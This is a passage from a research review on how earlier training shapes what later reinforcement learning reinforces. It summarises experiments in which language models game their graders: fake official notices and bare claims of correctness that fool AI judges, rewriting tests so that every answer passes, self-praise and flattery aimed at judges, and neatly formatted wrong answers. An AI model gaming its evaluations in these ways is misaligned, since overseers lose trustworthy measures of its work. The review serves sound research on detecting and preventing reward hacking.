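Hedging is harder to predict because different rewards affect it differently. Reward models mostly penalise expressions of doubt, while a verifier that checks only the final result does not score them. Such a verifier still discourages refusing to answer, since "I don't know" earns 0 and a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 on average.

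Rubrics can reward caveats directly. In the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, 8.4 per cent of the weight was for safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a healthcare provider before acting. The model earned 25.6 per cent of these points before training and 60.4 per cent after, the largest gain of any category. Without the rubric, the judges rated the answers slightly less safe after training, despite the added disclaimers.

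The same stock sentence can satisfy a rubric's disclaimer criterion on almost any medical question. To test whether the model has learned when a warning is needed, one can count disclaimers on questions whose rubrics don't ask for one. If disclaimers become as common on those questions as on the ones that do, the model has picked up a general habit. In the HealthBench results, disclaimer credit rose from 45.4 to 56.2 per cent on questions outside the training set, which is some evidence that the behaviour spreads.

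### Confident errors across training stages

A model can also be overconfident without confident wording. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that models gave to their own answers on 22,267 factual questions. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 95 per cent. Released instruction-tuned models made many more of these errors than their base models did.

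| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, instruct | Confident answers that were wrong, base | Confident answers that were wrong, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |

The tuned models were confident more often, and the last two columns, calculated from the published counts, show that high confidence also became a less reliable sign of a correct answer.

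Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the models' parameters, but their comparison only partly supports this. They tested three instruct models with both the usual chat format and the plain prompts used for base models. Switching to plain prompts removed 49 per cent of the increase in Mistral-7B, 66 per cent in Qwen3-8B and 85 per cent in LLaMA-3-8B. Comparisons of checkpoints from different stages should therefore use the same prompt format for every checkpoint.

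Preference tuning can add to a model's confident errors. In one run on a LLaMA-3.1 SFT checkpoint, DPO raised the number from 102 to 132. The amount of training also matters: Mistral-7B-Instruct went from 1,615 confident errors to 1,630 after one pass through the preference data, and to 2,409 after eight. Huang and colleagues point out that the DPO objective always rewards a wider gap between the chosen and rejected answers, however wide the gap already is. That explains why the pressure to widen the gap never quite stops, but it doesn't prove that a model must become more confident on unrelated questions.

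They also followed LLaMA-3.1-8B from the base model through SFT, DPO and RLVR. In their account, SFT narrows the model's range of candidate answers, and preference tuning then increases the top answer's lead over the rest. They give RLVR no separate role, so it is unclear whether training with a verifier adds to the overconfidence or reduces it. Comparing the DPO and RLVR checkpoints directly would require counting confident right answers as well as confident errors, because RL may make both more common.

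Token probability is not the same as hedging in words. A model can write "probably" with near certainty, or state a bare fact to which it gave a low probability. None of these studies counts hedging phrases separately for right and wrong answers at each training stage. A tester who does so can measure how informative the hedges are with

$$D=L(p_{\text{hedge, wrong}})-L(p_{\text{hedge, right}})$$

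where $L$ is the log-odds. In the earlier example, where the hedging rates for wrong and right answers went from 40 and 10 per cent to 60 per cent for both, $D$ falls from 1.8 to zero. If later RL instead raised the rates to 64 and 23 per cent, the model would hedge far more often, but $D$ would still be 1.8.

Asking a model to be more cautious can do more harm than good. When Huang and colleagues told LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct to express uncertainty, confident errors fell by 5.6 per cent, but the model kept only 65.2 per cent of its correct answers. Rewarding cautious language regardless of accuracy could have a similar effect.

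### Why these changes are not carryover

None of these studies varies the preference tuning that came before the RL. Mahmoud and colleagues changed the judge, Liu and colleagues changed the loss and the data, and Alam and Rastogi changed the reward. Their results show how later training affects length and caveats, but not whether earlier preference tuning contributed to those effects. If responses from a matched model without preference tuning had also grown to 5,778 characters under the same rubric, there would be no carryover.

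Alam and Rastogi came closest to the missing comparison in a second task, scheduling as many activities as possible without overlaps. They rewarded the model for sorting the activities during the first 10, 20 or 30 updates, then for a correct final answer during the rest of the 120 updates. After 10 updates with the sorting reward, the model recovered and learned the task. After 30, its accuracy did not improve even on the training problems, perhaps because it produced so few correct answers by then that GRPO rarely had one to reinforce. An earlier reward can therefore limit what a model learns from a later one. However, the first stage was RL, not preference tuning, and making it longer also left fewer updates for the second.

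Measuring carryover in length needs its own scale, because length is not a percentage. Suppose answer lengths in the starting model are roughly normally distributed, with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, and the later reward rises by $c$ for each extra token. The ideal formula for RL with a KL penalty then gives

$$\mu_{\text{after}}=\mu_{\text{before}}+\frac{s^2c}{\beta}$$

If two models' response lengths have the same variance, their responses lengthen by the same number of tokens, so the gap between them stays constant. The ratio between their lengths stays constant if the reward instead rises with the logarithm of length, because each additional sentence adds less reward, and log-lengths are normally distributed with equal variance.

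Whether lengths are compared by difference or by ratio can reverse the conclusion. If the control's answers grow from an average of 200 tokens to 600 during later RL, and the tuned model's grow from 300 to 800, the gap doubles from 100 tokens to 200, but the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.33. A tester should therefore choose the scale before the run, by checking how the later judge's score changes with length in the starting models' answers. The token limit should also be well above the lengths the answers are expected to reach. Mahmoud and colleagues capped answers at 2,000 tokens, and if both models' answers reach such a cap, the gap will close even if the preference for long answers remains.

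## Experiments that change the starting model and hold later training fixed

Several recent experiments take models with different earlier training and give them the same later training. They are the closest causal evidence that a model's earlier training affects which behaviors RL reinforces, though none of them uses an AI judge's preferences to instill verbosity, hedging or flattery.

### Planting patterns that fool a judge

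In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems. The only reward came from an AI judge that compared each answer with the known result. Such judges sometimes accept answers that contain no mathematics. The experiment covered 14 families of these empty answers, including stray punctuation, bare claims to be correct, fake official notices, and introductions to reasoning that never follows.

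Only 19 of 174,760 answers sampled from the original model belonged to any of the families of empty answers, so Lyu and colleagues trained the model to write them. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some with empty ones. Each family made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 per cent of the examples, with a different share in each of three starting models. How often a model wrote answers from a family therefore didn't depend on how easily that family fooled a judge.

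Before RL, they measured both quantities. Propensity $p$ is the share of a starting model's answers that belong to the family, and the false-acceptance rate $a$ is how often the judge marks the family's typical answer correct. With $N$ answers in each training step, exposure is

$$E=N\,p\,a$$

or the number of wrongly rewarded answers to expect per step at the start of training.

The 36 main runs used GRPO for 300 steps without a KL penalty. Three of them were controls that started from a model without planted patterns. Four judges scored training on both hard and easy problems, and three more scored training on hard problems only. Lyu and colleagues counted a family as exploited when wrong but accepted answers of that kind rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests.

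The model exploited at least one family in 12 runs. In all 12, it first exploited the family with the highest exposure. The judge accepted that family more often than any other in only six of these runs, and the model wrote it more often than any other in only two. In five runs, neither was true.

The three controls come closest to measuring carryover. They used the same judge and problems as three of the seeded runs, in all of which the model exploited the judge. It did so in none of the controls. At natural rates, exposure in the controls would have been below 0.03 even if the judge had accepted every empty answer.

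The evidence for the effect of dose alone is weaker. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, the model exploited none of 112 combinations of run and family at the lowest dose, 2 at the middle dose and 7 at the highest ($p=0.056$). The false-acceptance rate alone also predicted well whether the model would exploit a family at all. A randomly chosen exploited family had a higher false-acceptance rate than a randomly chosen unexploited one 93.7 per cent of the time, and higher exposure 97.4 per cent of the time. Propensity was most useful for predicting which of several flaws the model would exploit first.

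### Exposure in a step of 256 answers

Six further runs tested the product directly. Each starting model had only two planted families, which together made up 3 to 3.8 per cent of its fine-tuning data. One family was more common, and the other fooled the judge more often. Two of these runs used the same judge, and each step had 32 problems with eight answers each, 256 in total.

| Run | Planted family | Propensity | Answers per step | False acceptance | Exposure |
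|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claims of authority | 2.13% | 5.5 | 61% | 3.33 |
| A | Explanations without any working | 0.59% | 1.5 | 90% | 1.35 |
| B | Explanations without any working | 1.40% | 3.6 | 90% | 3.23 |
| B | Fake official notices | 1.87% | 4.8 | 30% | 1.43 |

In run A, the judge was more lenient towards empty explanations, but the model exploited claims of authority first because it wrote them nearly four times as often. In run B, the model wrote fake notices more often, but it exploited empty explanations first because the judge accepted them three times as often. In all six runs, the model first exploited the family with the higher exposure, as Lyu and colleagues had predicted before training.

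Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, doubling exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began. The simplified equation for training without a KL penalty gives the same rule. With a bonus $b$, a habit that starts at a small share $p_0$ rises sharply after a time of about $1/(2bp_0)$, so halving its starting share delays it as much as halving its bonus.

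### Hard prompts and later takeovers

All 12 runs with exploitation used hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. The model exploited nothing on easy problems, which the original model had solved five to seven times, although some families had exposures as high as 9.4.

GRPO's comparison within each group explains much of the difference. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight answers to a prompt, each accepted answer has an advantage of

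$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Early in training, the more gullible judges accepted about 21 per cent of answers to hard problems and 64 per cent of answers to easy ones. The formula gives an accepted answer an advantage of 1.81 on a hard problem and 0.70 on an easy one, so an accepted exploit counts about 2.6 times as much on a hard problem.

The judge also rejects some exploits, and those rejections count against the pattern. On average, the advantage of a planted answer is proportional to

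$$\frac{a-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

For a family that the judge accepts 61 per cent of the time, this is 0.98 on the hard problems and −0.06 on the easy ones. An exploit does better than an ordinary answer when most ordinary answers fail, and slightly worse when most succeed. The hard and easy problems also came from a different mix of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

If the same applies to an AI judge that grades open-ended answers, flattery should spread fastest on prompts where the model's other answers score poorly. A tester who checks only easy requests could miss its early spread.

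The same formula explains why a second pattern can later replace the first. In two of the six runs with two planted families, the judge accepted the more common family 69 per cent of the time and the rarer one 86 per cent. Both rates were well above the starting acceptance rate of about 22 per cent, so RL could reinforce both families. The more common one grew first. Once it filled most groups, the average acceptance rate was close to 69 per cent, and further copies of it had almost no advantage. The rarer family still had an advantage of about $(0.86-0.69)/0.46\approx0.37$. It took over in both runs, becoming an exploit 10 steps after the first family did in one run and 130 steps after in the other.

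One pattern can replace another only if the model still writes the better-rewarded one. In run A, the model had stopped writing empty explanations by the time they would have earned more reward than claims of authority, and the claims of authority remained. Earlier training can therefore have a lasting effect even when the judge would prefer something else.

Blocking a known flaw also has limited value if the model can exploit another almost as easily. In two repeated runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected the family the model had exploited first in the original runs. The model exploited another family instead, starting only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs. In two other runs, they blocked the family that the judge accepted most often, and the model exploited the same family as before.

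### From empty answers to compliments and length

To measure exposure for flattery, a tester has to redefine false acceptance, because a planted pattern replaces the answer, whereas a compliment accompanies an answer that may be right or wrong. The tester could show the judge the same poor answers with and without a compliment and count how often the compliment turns a rejection into an acceptance.

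Suppose a compliment earns a false reward 4 per cent of the time. In a step of 256 answers, a tuned model that compliments users in 33 per cent of its answers writes about 84 compliments, and about 3.4 of them earn a false reward. A control model that does so in 10 per cent of its answers writes about 26, and about one earns a false reward. The tuned model therefore starts with 3.3 times the exposure to false rewards, even though the judge's error rate is the same for both models. If the judge gives scores instead of verdicts, the average change in score caused by a compliment would replace the 4 per cent.

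Such a head start probably matters more when the habit is rarer in the control. RL can hardly reinforce an empty answer that the model writes once in 10,000 attempts. But a judge that favours long answers can reward the longest from the first step, because answers to the same prompt always vary in length. Many SFT models also write caveats and compliments without preference tuning. Of the habits considered here, self-praise aimed at a grader is likely to be the rarest at the start, so the experiment is most informative about that habit.

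Unlike ordinary habits, the planted patterns are also mutually exclusive. An answer that consists of stray punctuation can't also be a fake notice, so one family displaces the rest. But a single answer can be long, cautious and flattering, and a judge can reward all three at once. For ordinary habits, then, which one comes first matters less than how much each one grows.

The experiment is strong evidence that a model's starting propensity can determine which flaw RL finds. But it covered only one small model for 300 steps, and preference tuning might install a habit differently from SFT on a fixed set of empty answers. The experiment's thresholds and timings therefore shouldn't be used to predict flattery in a large model.

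### Cheating that returns from a few examples

Lyu and colleagues planted their patterns deliberately, but in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), another model produced the unwanted examples without being asked to. The task is to reach a target number by combining a set of numbers with arithmetic, and to put the result into a program that comes with a test. A model can edit both the program and the test, so it can cheat, for instance by rewriting the test so that every answer passes. The training reward checks only whether the test passes, while a hidden check shows whether the arithmetic is right.

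OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 example solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2 per cent of those passed by cheating. After SFT on this data, the models hardly cheated, but several learned to cheat within the first 100 steps of GRPO. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96.3 per cent of problems when it always chose its most probable next token, and on 85.0 per cent when it sampled normally.

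The control for that model had SFT on the same data without the cheating examples, then went through the same RL. It cheated on almost no problems throughout RL and by the end solved about 78 per cent correctly. Nearly all the other model's final cheating therefore depended on the cheating examples, which were a small part of its SFT data.

This result shows that a contaminated model and a clean one can both have rates near zero in tests before RL and still differ widely after it. To rule out a propensity above 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, a tester needs about 3,000 independent answers without a single instance of the behaviour.

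The starting data didn't fully determine whether a model cheated. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to cheat under RL without first seeing examples of cheating, and Llama 3.1 8B resisted even after seeing them. Khalifa and colleagues also trained three smaller models on 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 per cent were cheating. In Llama 3.2 3B, cheating emerged sooner with the larger shares, but all three versions ended with cheating rates near 80 per cent. In Qwen2.5-3B, the rate levelled off at about 19 per cent in the 5 per cent version and at 45 to 52 per cent in the others. The effect of the same difference in starting data can therefore fade in one model and last to the end of training in another.

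This result may not extend to flattery, because successful cheating turned a failed problem into a full pass, and few compliments would raise the reward that much. If a judge only slightly preferred praise, RL would take much longer to increase flattery from a very low rate, and ordinary differences between answers might obscure the signal. The experiment supports the narrower claim that RL can recover a habit from a very low starting rate when the reward for it is large and reliable.

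### Equal rates after SFT, unequal changes afterwards

Exposure depends on how often a model shows a pattern at the start. Two models that show a pattern equally often at the start can still respond differently to the same training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) found this for refusals of harmful requests.

The researchers made six versions of a partly pretrained OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters. They pretrained each version on another 500 million tokens, about 1 per cent of what the model had already been trained on, and used a different kind of text for each. One version was trained on ordinary web pages, and another on harmful scenarios with unsafe draft replies and critiques of them. All six then had the same SFT, which trained them to refuse, and the same DPO on preferences from AI feedback.

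After SFT, the web version refused 89.5 per cent of harmful requests and the safety version 88.2 per cent. DPO lowered the web version's rate by 32.2 points and the safety version's by 24.0, to about 57 and 64 per cent. The safety version's log-odds of refusal minus the web version's went from −0.13 to +0.29.

The same thing happened when Lu and colleagues used RL with a verifier, training both SFT models with GRPO to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The models learned the task about equally well, reaching 59.4 and 58.7 per cent accuracy, but the web version's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety version's by only 6.1. The reward never scored refusals, so RL can reduce a habit that the verifier doesn't check, and do so at different rates in models that began almost level.

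A public model with the right rate of flattery therefore can't replace a control from the same SFT checkpoint. Finding no gap before RL also doesn't rule out carryover afterwards, because preference tuning may change how easily later training shifts a habit without changing how often the habit appears on the test.

There is less reason to expect this effect in large released models. The safety version's protection was 9.1 points when the extra text equalled about 1 per cent of earlier pretraining, 3.0 points at 0.1 per cent (with wide variation between runs), and about 0.5 points at 0.0125 per cent. The protection also disappeared when other web text followed the safety text.

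Lu and colleagues tested sycophancy and found no stable difference between the six versions. The ranking changed depending on whether they measured sycophancy from answer probabilities, with or without the chat format, or from the models' written answers. The study therefore supports being cautious in general about matching models by behaviour, but it does not show that late pretraining affects later sycophancy.

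Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for accuracy in *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*. They trained some models with SFT and others with on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores each token that the student writes. Among models with comparable accuracy after this stage, the distilled ones were more accurate after the same RLVR, and the gap widened as RL continued.

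### Preferences that survive SFT, DPO and GRPO

Only one of these experiments compares different orders of SFT, DPO and GRPO while controlling the data at each stage. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions that two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually answered differently. They trained models on mixtures in which anywhere from none to all of the answers matched one group. They then measured the share of the model's answers that matched that group, counting only answers that matched either group.

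In the first part, the earlier stages used balanced data and only the last stage's data favoured a group. The models usually became more one-sided than the data. SFT followed by DPO and then GRPO exaggerated the imbalance least. Swapping the last two stages exaggerated it much more.

The second part bears more directly on carryover. Eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B began with different preferences, from almost fully Republican to almost fully Democratic, and the last training stage used every possible mixture of Republican and Democratic data. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data could return any of them to neutral. DPO needed a clear majority of opposing answers when the original preference was strong. When SFT was followed by DPO and then GRPO, the starting preference had the most influence on the result, and for some starting models no final mixture restored neutrality.

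The weak exaggeration and strong persistence may have the same cause. DPO made the models very confident, so most of the answers sampled during GRPO would have been the same. If a model chooses one option with a probability of 99 per cent, all eight answers in a group agree 92 per cent of the time. These groups give GRPO no training signal, so it can do little to strengthen or reverse the preference.

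Liu and colleagues suggest that the loss of variety may explain the weaker exaggeration, but there is another possible explanation for the persistence. On the path from SFT through DPO to GRPO, both SFT and DPO used the original mixture before the GRPO stage, which was meant to change it. On the shorter path from SFT to GRPO, only SFT used it. The starting preference may have lasted longer because the model had more training on it, whatever the order of the methods.

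For habits of style, the mechanism should matter only when preference tuning makes a habit nearly universal. In the earlier example, where 33 per cent of answers contain a compliment, nearly every group of eight includes answers with and without one for GRPO to compare. If 99 per cent of answers contained compliments, few groups would include an answer without one for a later judge that penalizes compliments to score higher.

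A model's final score may also not reflect its earlier preference. Liu and colleagues took models that had completed three stages and fine-tuned them on answers from the group they now opposed. In models that had favoured the same side throughout, 25 to 28 per cent of the relevant answers switched. The share was 83 per cent in models that had gone from Republican to Democratic and 62 per cent in those that had gone the other way, both of which were being trained back towards their first preference.

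A flattery test could also measure relearning. If later RL seems to have removed the habit, the tester can train the tuned model and the control on a few flattering answers and see whether the tuned model learns to flatter faster than the control. The survey results don't show that it would, because they concern multiple-choice opinions, the training data stated the preferred answers outright, and the relearning figures come from one model on one political division.

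### Character training against an opposing reward

Only one of these experiments used an AI judge in the earlier training. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution, a written set of rules for its character. These included being honest, avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation, as well as preferring certain cheeses and favouring America. The model was trained on synthetic documents, then with SFT, and finally with GRPO, using a judge that scored how well its answers followed the constitution. They then gave this model and the original the same RL that rewarded breaking a rule.

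In one version, later training rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82 per cent of such requests in a separate test, and the character-trained models to 60 per cent, a difference of 1.1 in log-odds. By step 120 the rates were nearly equal. An experiment that ended at step 60 would have found substantial carryover and missed that it mostly disappeared with further training.

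Even the difference at step 60 may have had little to do with the rule against harm, because a model whose constitution left that rule out learned the behaviour about as slowly. Extra training of any kind might have slowed the learning. Experiments on preference tuning should therefore include a control model that gets a similar amount of training without the judge's preferences, such as DPO with shuffled labels.

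In the other version, the later reward came from programming tasks that the model could pass by cheating. The character-trained models learned to cheat on similar tasks. But on short writing tasks with an obvious way to game the grading, they gamed it only about half as often as the original model did after the same RL. Character training had lost most of its effect where the new reward directly opposed it, but kept some where the new reward didn't apply.

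This suggests testing for flattery on prompts unlike those used in later RL. Training with a judge that penalises compliments in essay feedback might remove them there but leave them in medical or personal advice. The evidence for this is indirect because Khursheed and colleagues studied cheating, which is a different behaviour from flattery, and used one model, one round of character training for each constitution, and deliberately contrived rewards.

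Persistence varied even between the two preferences that were unrelated to the later rewards. The preference for certain cheeses mostly survived both kinds of RL, but the preference for America often weakened, even when the constitution judge continued to score some of the answers. Both preferences came from the same documents, SFT and judge, so the survival of one habit from a round of training is weak evidence about whether another from that round will survive.

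## Keeping the same judge or changing it

Those experiments changed the starting model and held the later reward fixed. A developer, however, usually already has a preference-tuned model and must choose which judge will score it next.

A new judge can affect an inherited habit only through the scores it gives to the model's answers. Its premium for a habit is the average change in score when an answer gains the habit and nothing else changes. If a judge that rewards compliments is replaced by one with zero premium for them, compliments should stay about as common as before, and removing them requires a judge that scores answers lower for containing them.

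Even then, the effect of preference tuning may persist, because under the ideal formula the choice of judge doesn't change the log-odds gap between the tuned model and its control. But without a KL penalty, the judge can widen or close that gap.

### A known bias added to a clean judge

A real judge's premium is hard to isolate because its biases are mixed with its assessment of quality. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the problem by adding the bias themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, computes the reward as

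$$r=J_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,b$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is a rubric score between 0 and 1, and $b$ is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't. In the main experiments $\alpha$ was 0.5, so a poor answer with a clean score of 0.3 and the feature beat a good answer with 0.7 and no feature. "Clean" means only that nobody added a bonus, and the judge may still have had biases of its own. In a check on samples from 24 training steps, its scores differed from human ones by 0.095 on average.

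The experimenters trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following prompts and on medical questions, and rewarded one of four features in each run. They counted exploitation as starting at the step when the bonus had clearly raised the average score and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers.

| Rewarded feature | Prompts | Onset | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm closing phrases | Medical | Step 68 | 1.02 |
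| Particular words | Medical | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| Fixed format | Instructions | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Medical | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | Step 478 | 0.53 |
| Warm closing phrases | Instructions | None | – |
| Fixed format | Medical | None | – |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appears in answers that do the task well (a clean score above 0.5) with how often it appears in the rest. A value above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers. Wang and colleagues calculated it from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation began. Features with lower ratios mostly took off later, with a rank correlation of −0.83 across the six runs. They attribute this to RL reinforcing features along with the good work they accompany, which doesn't help features found mainly in poor answers.

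The odds ratio probably doesn't fully explain the delayed onset. If half of the plain answers succeed, a ratio of 0.53 means that about 35 per cent of self-praising answers do. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, self-praise would lower the average clean score by 0.15 but earn a bonus of 0.5, so it should still spread quickly once the model writes it. The onset would also be delayed if the model rarely wrote self-praise to begin with, which the ratio doesn't measure. Wang and colleagues suggest this rarity as the reason the model never exploited the bonus in two settings.

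Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 made the favoured phrase spread faster but had almost no effect on the fixed format. The phrase took 80 steps rather than 139 to appear in 20 per cent of high-scoring medical answers, while the format took 169 rather than 171. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the format in only 66 per cent of attempts and the other three features in at least 95 per cent, so the format may have been limited by the model's ability to write it.

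All eight settings in CHERRL gave the same bonus, but the model began exploiting it early in some, late in others and never in two. Preference tuning could affect whether and when exploitation begins by making the model more likely to produce the rewarded feature. CHERRL didn't test this, because every run started from the same model.

### Answers that also satisfy the next judge

Preference tuning can teach a model to satisfy judges that took no part in it. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer school maths problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. DPO then trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted. On 1,319 test problems, its pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.20. In a control, DPO used preferences chosen by checking answers against the correct result. The judge's scores did not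 inflate and accuracy rose slightly, so the false approval came from the judge's labels, not from DPO itself.

Zhou then gave the answers to judges from other model families, without any further training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | After | Change in log-odds | Lead of right answers, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65.1% | 90.6% | +1.6 | 31.3 points | 5.9 points |
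| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | +0.9 | 37.7 points | 16.5 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | +1.2 | 20.7 points | 5.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | +0.4 | 27.0 points | 8.2 points |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers than before, though the Llama judge's rise in log-odds was only about a fifth of the training judge's. The last two columns matter more for later RL because they show how much more often each judge accepts right answers than wrong ones, which is the signal a second round would train on. For the Llama judge, this gap fell from 27 points to 8. Switching to that judge would still reward accuracy, but much more weakly than it would have without the first round.

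Combining judges didn't solve the problem. After self-play, a panel that accepted an answer only if the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted it still passed 55 per cent of wrong answers. When Zhou used the panel as the training reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41 to 73 per cent. A Qwen3-14B judge not used in training also accepted more wrong answers, 85 per cent instead of 56. Training the Qwen model against the Llama judge alone left its pass rate 40 points above its accuracy.

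Changing the judging procedure worked much better. The Qwen judge still accepted 71.9 per cent of the wrong answers when Zhou told it to recompute the answer and reject anything uncertain, but only 1.2 per cent when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. This works because a maths problem has an answer the judge can work out in advance, but a judge can't decide in the same way how warm or cautious a reply should be. Zhou leaves open-ended answers to future work.

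The size of the effect depends on how often the model is wrong. A judge's pass rate can exceed the model's accuracy only if the judge passes wrong answers, so the excess can't be larger than the share of wrong answers, which was 79 per cent at the start. Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by making the model answer without reasoning first. When the model could reason first, the excess was only 9 to 13 points. Results also varied between runs. With Gemma 3 12B as both model and judge, the pass rate inflated in three of five runs.

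The answers that fooled the judges were shorter than before and neatly laid out, but contained faulty arithmetic. Self-play had therefore taught the model to make plausible errors rather than to pad or flatter. Zhou rescored the answers but did not run a second round of RL, so the experiment shows how much corrective signal a new judge would provide, but not how training on that signal would change the model.

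### Whether a stronger judge helps

In Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, the judge varied while the training recipe stayed the same. The study trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school maths by GRPO, in 12 combinations of model and judge. None of the judges saw the correct answer. The measure of damage was the fooled fraction,

$$h=\frac{f-f_0}{1-f_0}$$

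where $f_0$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted at the start and $f$ the share it accepts later. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every wrong answer now passes.

Judges that were initially better at scoring right answers above wrong ones tended to be fooled less, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between that initial ability and $h$ late in training across the 12 combinations. For the smaller model, $h$ was 0.98 with a Qwen judge of 1.5 billion parameters, 0.82 with one of 3 billion and 0.37 with one of 7 billion. However, size did not predict $h$ well across families. With judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, $h$ was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo 2, so a developer who swaps one judge for another of similar size could either raise or lower $h$.

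Judge-trained models gained little real accuracy. No combination raised average accuracy on test problems by more than 4 percentage points, while a control rewarded for correct answers gained 5.4 points with the larger model. The smaller model showed no clear gain even when rewarded for correct answers, so its flat accuracy can't be attributed to the judges.

Wang also rescored the wrong answers that had fooled their original judges, using a Llama judge not used in those runs. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge hardly fooled the Llama judge, with $h$ values of 0.05 and −0.18. Answers that had fooled the two stronger Qwen judges were more successful, with values of 0.07 to 0.36, although some of these were correct answers that the scoring program had misread. One possible explanation is that a weak judge has many faults that a new judge will not share, whereas an answer that fools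 a strong judge is plausible enough to fool other judges too. If so, changing the judge should help most when the first one was weak. Wang's count of error types did not show why the answers transferred differently.

The study used small models, judges that replied only yes or no, and two to four runs per combination. Wang discloses that the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 ran all the computations and wrote the manuscript under his direction, so independent replication is more desirable.

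Letting the judge reason before it gives a score also helps somewhat. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, models trained with 1.7-billion-parameter judges eventually got very high scores from those judges, whether or not the judges reasoned. The reference judge's scores for these models collapsed when the training judge didn't reason, but peaked higher and then fell less when it did.

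### What the gap between two judges can miss

A developer can watch for such a decline by having a second judge score the same answers throughout training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. Both scores rose at first, but the reference score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the reference score fell about 22 points from its peak.

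One judge may simply be stricter than the other, so Yang and colleagues do not interpret the size of the gap between their scores. They rely instead on the scores moving in opposite directions, which a constant difference in strictness can't produce. They also count overclaims, the criteria that the training judge marks as met and the reference judge rejects. The opposite disagreement never exceeded 3.1 per cent, so almost all of the training judge's errors favoured the model.

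A taste for a particular habit doesn't behave like strictness, though, because its effect grows as the habit spreads. Let $Q$ be true quality, $p$ the share of answers with the habit, and $b_T$ and $b_R$ the premiums of the training and reference judges. Leaving out constant strictness, the average scores are

$$T=Q+b_T\,p,\qquad R=Q+b_R\,p,\qquad T-R=(b_T-b_R)\,p$$

Suppose a habit spreads from 10 to 90 per cent of answers without changing their quality, and the training judge adds 0.1 for it. If the reference judge also adds 0.1, both average scores rise by 0.08 and the gap stays at zero, so the run looks like an improvement. If the reference judge instead subtracts 0.1, its average score falls by 0.08 and the run looks harmful. Divergence therefore detects only the part of a bias that the two judges don't share, and it can exaggerate that part. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a reference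 judge whose errors change with the model could mislead them. They also examined the answers and found that late ones were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, which supports their interpretation.

In CHERRL, the training reward and the judge in one test may both have favored self-praise. On instruction-following prompts, the run that rewarded self-praise scored 23.7 on a test with strict checks, compared with 33.3 for the run without a bonus. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the self-praise run scored 10.5 and the run without a bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model comparing the answers favors such patterns.

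Yang and colleagues also tried changing the reward while keeping the same judge. Their method, rubric dropout, ignores a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each training step, and it ignores the same ones for every answer to a prompt. In the 8-billion-parameter model, dropping half the criteria raised the average reference score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent on medical questions and from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent on science questions. Peak scores hardly changed, so the benefit came from a smaller decline after the peak. Each condition had only one run.

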